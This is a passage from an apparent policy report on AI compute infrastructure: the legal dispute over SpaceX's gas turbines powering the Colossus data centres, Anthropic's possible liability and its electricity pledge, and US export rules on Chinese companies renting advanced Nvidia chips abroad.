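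Meanwhile SpaceX has been obtaining power that does not depend on the disputed turbines. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven in March and that its permit board upheld the decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November. The permanent turbines are late, so regulators have let some of the temporary ones run for five more months. By the start of December the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had connected Colossus II to its grid. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center To Its Grid* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that Musk put the new supply at almost a gigawatt, a figure the authority did not confirm.

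The dispute supports binding operators, but it also shows the limits of doing so. Residents and lawyers knew which companies to sue, yet the turbines ran for more than a year because the state exempted them and the federal government defended them. The case survived because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens enforce it. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Letting citizens enforce SB 53 would help less with AI clusters, because a camera cannot show that a training run has passed 10²⁶ operations. In Southaven, the news organisation Floodlight filmed the turbines with a thermal camera on a drone, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

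### Whether a tenant can be liable for the site

Anthropic is not a defendant in the Southaven case. The NAACP sued three weeks before Anthropic announced its deal with SpaceX, and the complaint mentions only Grok as the plant's purpose. Anthropic has since rented capacity at Colossus II, so some of its work has presumably run on the plant's power. That would probably not make it an operator of the plant, because nothing published suggests that it controls the turbines. But if the court stopped the turbines before SpaceX had enough other power, SpaceX might have to reduce what it supplies to tenants, including Anthropic.

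Residents may be more likely to succeed against a tenant when they sue over noise. A separate proposed class action in Mississippi names only xAI and SpaceX, which operate the plant, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. But on 2 December three homeowners in Vineland, New Jersey, sued Microsoft, DataOne and Nebius over a site that Microsoft neither owns nor runs. Freedom Bunker's *Walls Shaking At Night* (2026) reports that DataOne is developing the 300-megawatt campus for Nebius, a neocloud that sells the computing capacity to Microsoft under a deal worth roughly $17 billion.

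The site had 62 gas generators by June 2026. In September the state fined DataOne, the site's developer, $1.07 million for running them without air permits, but took no action against the tenant. Two earlier suits by residents had also named only DataOne. Microsoft responded that it expects its suppliers to meet their legal obligations. The homeowners will probably have to show that Microsoft did more than buy what the site produced. If they succeed, Anthropic could face similar claims near the sites it rents.

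Anthropic may also become answerable as an owner of generators. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion. If it owns or operates them once they are running, it could need its own air permits.

Campaigners already attribute pollution to the user, regardless of who holds the permits. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) puts Anthropic's air pollution footprint above that of SpaceX. Better Data Center Project estimates that power for Anthropic's contracted American sites could emit 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. All of California's power stations emitted about 31 million in 2024. The estimate assumes that extra demand on the grid makes gas and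 coal plants run harder, so it does not count any of the grid's existing wind or solar power toward Anthropic's supply. That is a reasonable way to measure the effect of new demand, but it gives a higher figure than the grid's average emissions would. Adding such totals to those of the sites' owners would count the same emissions twice.

### Anthropic's electricity pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover any increases its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices. The promise is about costs that would otherwise fall on other customers, although *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) describes it as paying the full cost of the electricity the data centres use. Anthropic will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and will work to bring new power generation online to match their needs. Where that generation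 isn't yet running, the company will estimate how much its demand has raised prices and cover the increase.

Under the pledge, Anthropic makes these commitments "directly" where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own workloads, but where it leases capacity from existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The sites Fluidstack is arranging for Anthropic seem to belong to the first group, and Colossus 1, which SpaceX had been running for almost two years, to the second.

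Anthropic mentioned the pledge again in May, in the same announcement as the Colossus deal. The company referred to "our data centers in the US" but did not say whether Colossus was one of them. Based on that wording and the February text, the full commitment probably does not apply to Colossus 1, although the site draws power from Memphis's public grid.

Colossus II is harder to classify because it existed when Anthropic first rented capacity there, but SpaceX has kept expanding it while Anthropic's contracts have grown. The site put less pressure on the grid while it ran mainly on its own turbines. Its new grid connection could raise other customers' bills if the Tennessee Valley Authority has to build more generating capacity or buy more power, though the authority says batteries at the site will help keep electricity affordable. Anthropic has not said whether it would pay for any such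 increase. The pledge is voluntary and gives Memphis households no evident right to claim the money, so for now they depend on the terms the authority and the local utility have agreed with SpaceX.

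## Renting chips across borders

The laws in the previous section cover models and sites within a government's own territory or market, but US export law also applies to American chips abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, needs a US licence to buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, even for a subsidiary in Malaysia. Until November 2026, companies and their lawyers generally believed that ByteDance could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without a licence.

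### Moving a chip and using one

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technology that leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change hands within one. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside these rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

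This distinction became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. An engineer in Beijing can train a model on a cluster in Malaysia by sending code and data over the internet, starting the run and downloading the weights when it finishes. Downloading a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

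In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China or Macau, so Chinese companies could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS restated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026.

The 2023 rule did not expressly cover a Malaysian cloud company that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the words "for an entity" could mean only the company receiving the chips, or also the company using them over a network. Most of the later dispute comes from this ambiguity.

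### Attempts to close the gap before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. According to CNAS, US law still did not require such checks in 2026, so the proposal apparently never took effect.

The Biden administration took a broader approach in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which put countries into three groups. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, and arms-embargoed countries such as China had none. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), dozens of countries in between, such as India and Poland, faced national caps on total computing power. Companies there could obtain more by qualifying for a special authorisation,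 which meant reassessing their business with arms-embargoed countries. A national cap also limits how many chips the country's cloud companies can rent out.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS issued guidance instead. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement on supplying chips or services to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called this a "red flag", a warning sign that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List, which names companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. But the guidance did not prohibit renting chips to a Chinese company to train an ordinary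 commercial model.

Another gap can arise when the chips are in China. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets a Chinese company import chips, that company might rent them to someone BIS would not have approved. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and includes customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s there.

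Congress has considered regulating remote access directly. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS license and penalise remote access to controlled items, as it already does for exports (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In June its sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The text proposed then, Lawler's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access broadly enough to include access that is merely negligent.

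The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. However, Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, in the final defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. It had not become law by the first days of December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

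### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted before Congress did. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which is binding while the public comments on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027. The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule and adds section 744.24 to the export regulations.

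Under this section, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if three conditions hold:

- The chips are going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The data centre gives, or will give, one or more covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). Covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
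- The exporter knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

BIS considers applications case by case, so the rule is a licence requirement rather than an outright ban.

TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. A covered customer exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s or five racks of GB200s.

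BIS has set this threshold well below what a company needs to train a leading model, which makes the limit harder to avoid by renting smaller clusters from several providers. On the assumptions used earlier for Colossus 1, 758 H100s would take about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for reporting a cluster under Executive Order 14110 was about 67 times as high.

The rule also counts "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one. It is unclear whether an operator must add its covered customers' rentals together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If ten Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s from the same data centre, each would be below the threshold, but their total would be more than six times the threshold.

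An operator may need a licence even if its chips stay where they are, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country. A Malaysian operator that lawfully bought chips for local customers would need a licence before renting enough of them to ByteDance. Operators that served covered customers before the rule and provide a "significant volume" of computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume".

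The rule also covers indirect use. Suppose a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the restriction applies if the exporter knows about the arrangement, and that it also covers a customer that merely provides models to a Chinese company. For data centres serving covered companies, the only exception is commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

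A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers report the deliveries. Section 744.24 has no such exemption for them, so an American cloud company that rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer may still need a licence.

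The new section does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. If SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a Chinese developer, section 744.24 would not apply, although older bans on supporting weapons programmes or military intelligence might.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS argues that some foreign rentals already required a licence before November. In its reading of the 2023 rule, chips in a data centre are "for" a Chinese company if that company has remote use of more than half of the centre's computing power. WilmerHale reports that BIS urges companies that broke this rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

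This interpretation surprised much of the industry. The National Law Review article on the rule mocks BIS for discovering that a ban had existed for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past deals "significant but contestable". BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and it had not publicly applied the 50% test to rentals. A company accused of breaking the older rule would therefore have a reasonable defence.

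BIS also may not have had the authority to issue every part of the new rule. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. BIS now treats a change in how an operator uses chips as a transfer of the chips, which brings rentals closer to what it already has the power to regulate, but a court might not accept that interpretation. The provisions in the AI Overwatch Act could settle the question for future rentals, but not necessarily for earlier ones.

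### Chinese companies that rent in South-East Asia

The best-documented case is ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud, which was founded in late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two planned to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for around $2.5 billion. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the report, says that Aolani would own and operate the chips and that initial payments had reportedly been made. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it was unclear who was paying for the expansion.

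ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research outside China and to serve its customers abroad, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance had already been renting H100s from Aolani since February 2025. Nvidia defended the arrangement, saying the export rules "by design" allowed cloud companies to build and operate outside controlled countries. Aolani said it followed those rules and its customers had no claim on the chips.

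Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging service, has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asian data centres from the American company Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on reports by the Financial Times and CNBC. The type of chip is not public, but many data centres that serve Chinese customers in the region have Blackwell chips. Oracle also runs the Stargate site at Abilene for OpenAI, so it supplies computing capacity to leading developers in both China and the United States.

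In the third case, the White House said that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. Moonshot later discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users. These reports do not give the number of chips in Thailand or the name of their owner.

| User | Provider | Place | Nvidia chips | Size relative to the new threshold |
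|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | 108 times |
| Tencent | Oracle | South-East Asia | 100,000, type not public | At least 132 times if all are as fast as an H100 |
| Moonshot | Not public | Thailand | Blackwell, number not public | Unknown |

*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, found that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training their latest language models in the region. They typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. However, Chinese rules prevent companies from sending private data abroad, so the companies still had to customise models for Chinese clients in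 China.

Under its 50% test, BIS could now argue that Aolani's supplier needed a licence if ByteDance was to use more than half of Aolani's data centre. Tencent could rent far more chips than ByteDance without meeting that test, as long as Oracle had enough other customers at the same sites. A test based on share therefore favours the largest providers, while the new threshold depends on how much computing power the Chinese customer can use.

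### What a foreign provider would have to report

Under the new rule, foreign data centres report little directly to the US government and give most of the information to the company that sells them chips. The seller must collect enough details of the data centre's customer checks to show BIS that it did not know of a restricted use. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the seller must resolve the doubt before the sale, or BIS will presume that the seller knew.

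*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) sets out most of the remaining duties. The table also includes requirements from Nvidia and the Malaysian government. The source for the Malaysian requirement is *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

| Who reports | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centre | Its chip supplier | Its customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer |
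| Chip supplier | BIS, if asked | Records of those checks |
| Chip supplier | BIS, every month | Deliveries to US-based companies in the five countries, with the parties, end users, product, speed, quantity and date |
| Foreign data centre | BIS | A licence application, if it serves covered customers above the threshold |
| Neocloud outside the US | Nvidia | The location of its chips, through Nvidia's tracking software |
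| Data centre in Malaysia | Malaysian government | GPU imports and power use, under a plan announced in November |

An operator with no Chinese customers may therefore never itself report to BIS. The routine reports do not include which models a customer trains or how many computing operations it uses. BIS could ask for these details when it considers a licence application, but a company that conceals its Chinese customers will not apply.

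The checks should work best for well-known companies, because an operator can easily recognise ByteDance or a subsidiary that ByteDance openly owns. In the Singaporean start-up example, however, an ownership check would find no link to China. The operator's power and network data might show that the start-up was training a model, but not that the model was for a customer in Shanghai. Operators may have to ask for the contracts their customers have signed with their own clients, which many customers will not want to share.

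Making chip sellers responsible for these checks also lets private companies decide how strictly to apply the rule. Nvidia had already told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. A provider with a cluster the size of the one planned for ByteDance could meet that condition and still rent Chinese companies 53 times as much computing power as the new threshold. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, citing CNBC, that after the rule came out, some sellers refused to supply providers that had any Chinese customers, even though the rule allows access below the threshold without a licence.

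### Whether the United States can stop the supply

People who prefer renting to selling argue that rented chips stay in places where the United States or its partners can cut off the supply. These governments cannot control a chip once it is sold to a company in China, but a foreign cloud company has a reason to obey them because it usually wants to keep buying American hardware.

The first weeks of the new rule give this argument some support. Leon reports that Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that providers that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones. The hourly price of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But the price had already begun falling in October, so the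 rule may not explain all of the decline. The figures come from a start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity and has an interest in publicising such changes.

These events show that the United States can quickly stop new supply, but they do not yet show that it can end existing rentals. At a data centre in Malaysia, only the operator or the Malaysian government can switch off the machines. An operator that ignores the February deadline mainly risks losing access to future chips. That would worry a company planning to expand more than one that could earn enough from the chips it already has. BIS has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

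Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that some Chinese companies were already contacting foreign data centres to reserve capacity before the rule. It is not known how much they secured or whether BIS will license any of it.

The supply argument also fails if the chips don't stay in the data centre. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department has been investigating it since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, which increased support in Congress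 for tighter controls.

A second case is similar, though it is less clear who owned the chips. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, which had first been in South-East Asian data centres. Location tracking would make such smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act would require a tracking or inventory system for advanced chips sent abroad, and congressional leaders also want to include the Act in the defence bill.

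### Whether anyone observed the use

Renting chips abroad could also help governments learn what Chinese developers are doing, because a foreign operator can keep records that a data centre in China would never share with them. The known cases offer little evidence that this has happened. The public learned about Aolani and Alibaba's training abroad from anonymous sources, not from any required report. The White House found out about Moonshot's use of chips in Thailand, but apparently only after the company had gained access.

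Before November, US export law placed no general duty on foreign operators to tell anyone that they were renting chips to a Chinese company, so the lack of useful reports does not prove that observation is impossible. The new rule should produce better information on customers' identities, but it also drives away many of the customers worth observing. A licence with conditions could preserve some oversight. For instance, BIS could let ByteDance keep renting 5,000 chips if the operator recorded how ByteDance used them and an inspector could examine the records. No such licence is public so far.

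### What renting gives a Chinese developer

Critics object that renting provides the capability that export controls were meant to deny. The planned ByteDance cluster would be about as fast as 82,000 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. A rule that stops ByteDance from owning those chips but lets it use them for a year would do little to slow its research.

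Cutting off access to rented chips would not undo a completed training run, because the developer could already have downloaded the model's weights. The November rule also removed an export control, introduced by the Biden administration with the diffusion rule, on the weights of advanced models. The Irish Times reports that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, so they could train a model on rented Nvidia chips and keep serving it from China after losing access to those chips. The power to withdraw rented chips is more useful against future training runs and against companies like Moonshot that want foreign chips to serve users.

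How much renting foreign chips helps Chinese developers depends on what else they could use. Tom's Hardware reports that China will have up to 3.5 million domestically designed AI chips this year, but that demand is well over 5 million. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Companies would not pay nearly five times the normal price if they had good substitutes, so foreign rentals probably give them a large advantage. The high price also creates a strong incentive to smuggle chips. Hindustan Times reports that traders began stockpiling restricted chips when buyers expected tighter rules.

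The two sides often disagree because they compare renting with different alternatives. If the alternative is selling the same chips to China, renting gives the United States more control, since it can at least threaten the operator's future supply. If Chinese companies would otherwise have no access to such chips, renting gives them valuable computing power, while the United States gains a limited ability to monitor and interrupt its use. The evidence on prices suggests that, if they couldn't rent, many companies would have to manage with fewer or worse chips, though some would turn to smugglers.

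By this reasoning, a Chinese company renting chips would pose the least risk in the United States, where American officials could inspect the site and a court could order the operator to stop. The November rule does not prohibit such rentals. But without the customer checks proposed in January 2024, BIS may learn more about a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia than about one renting the same number in Virginia.
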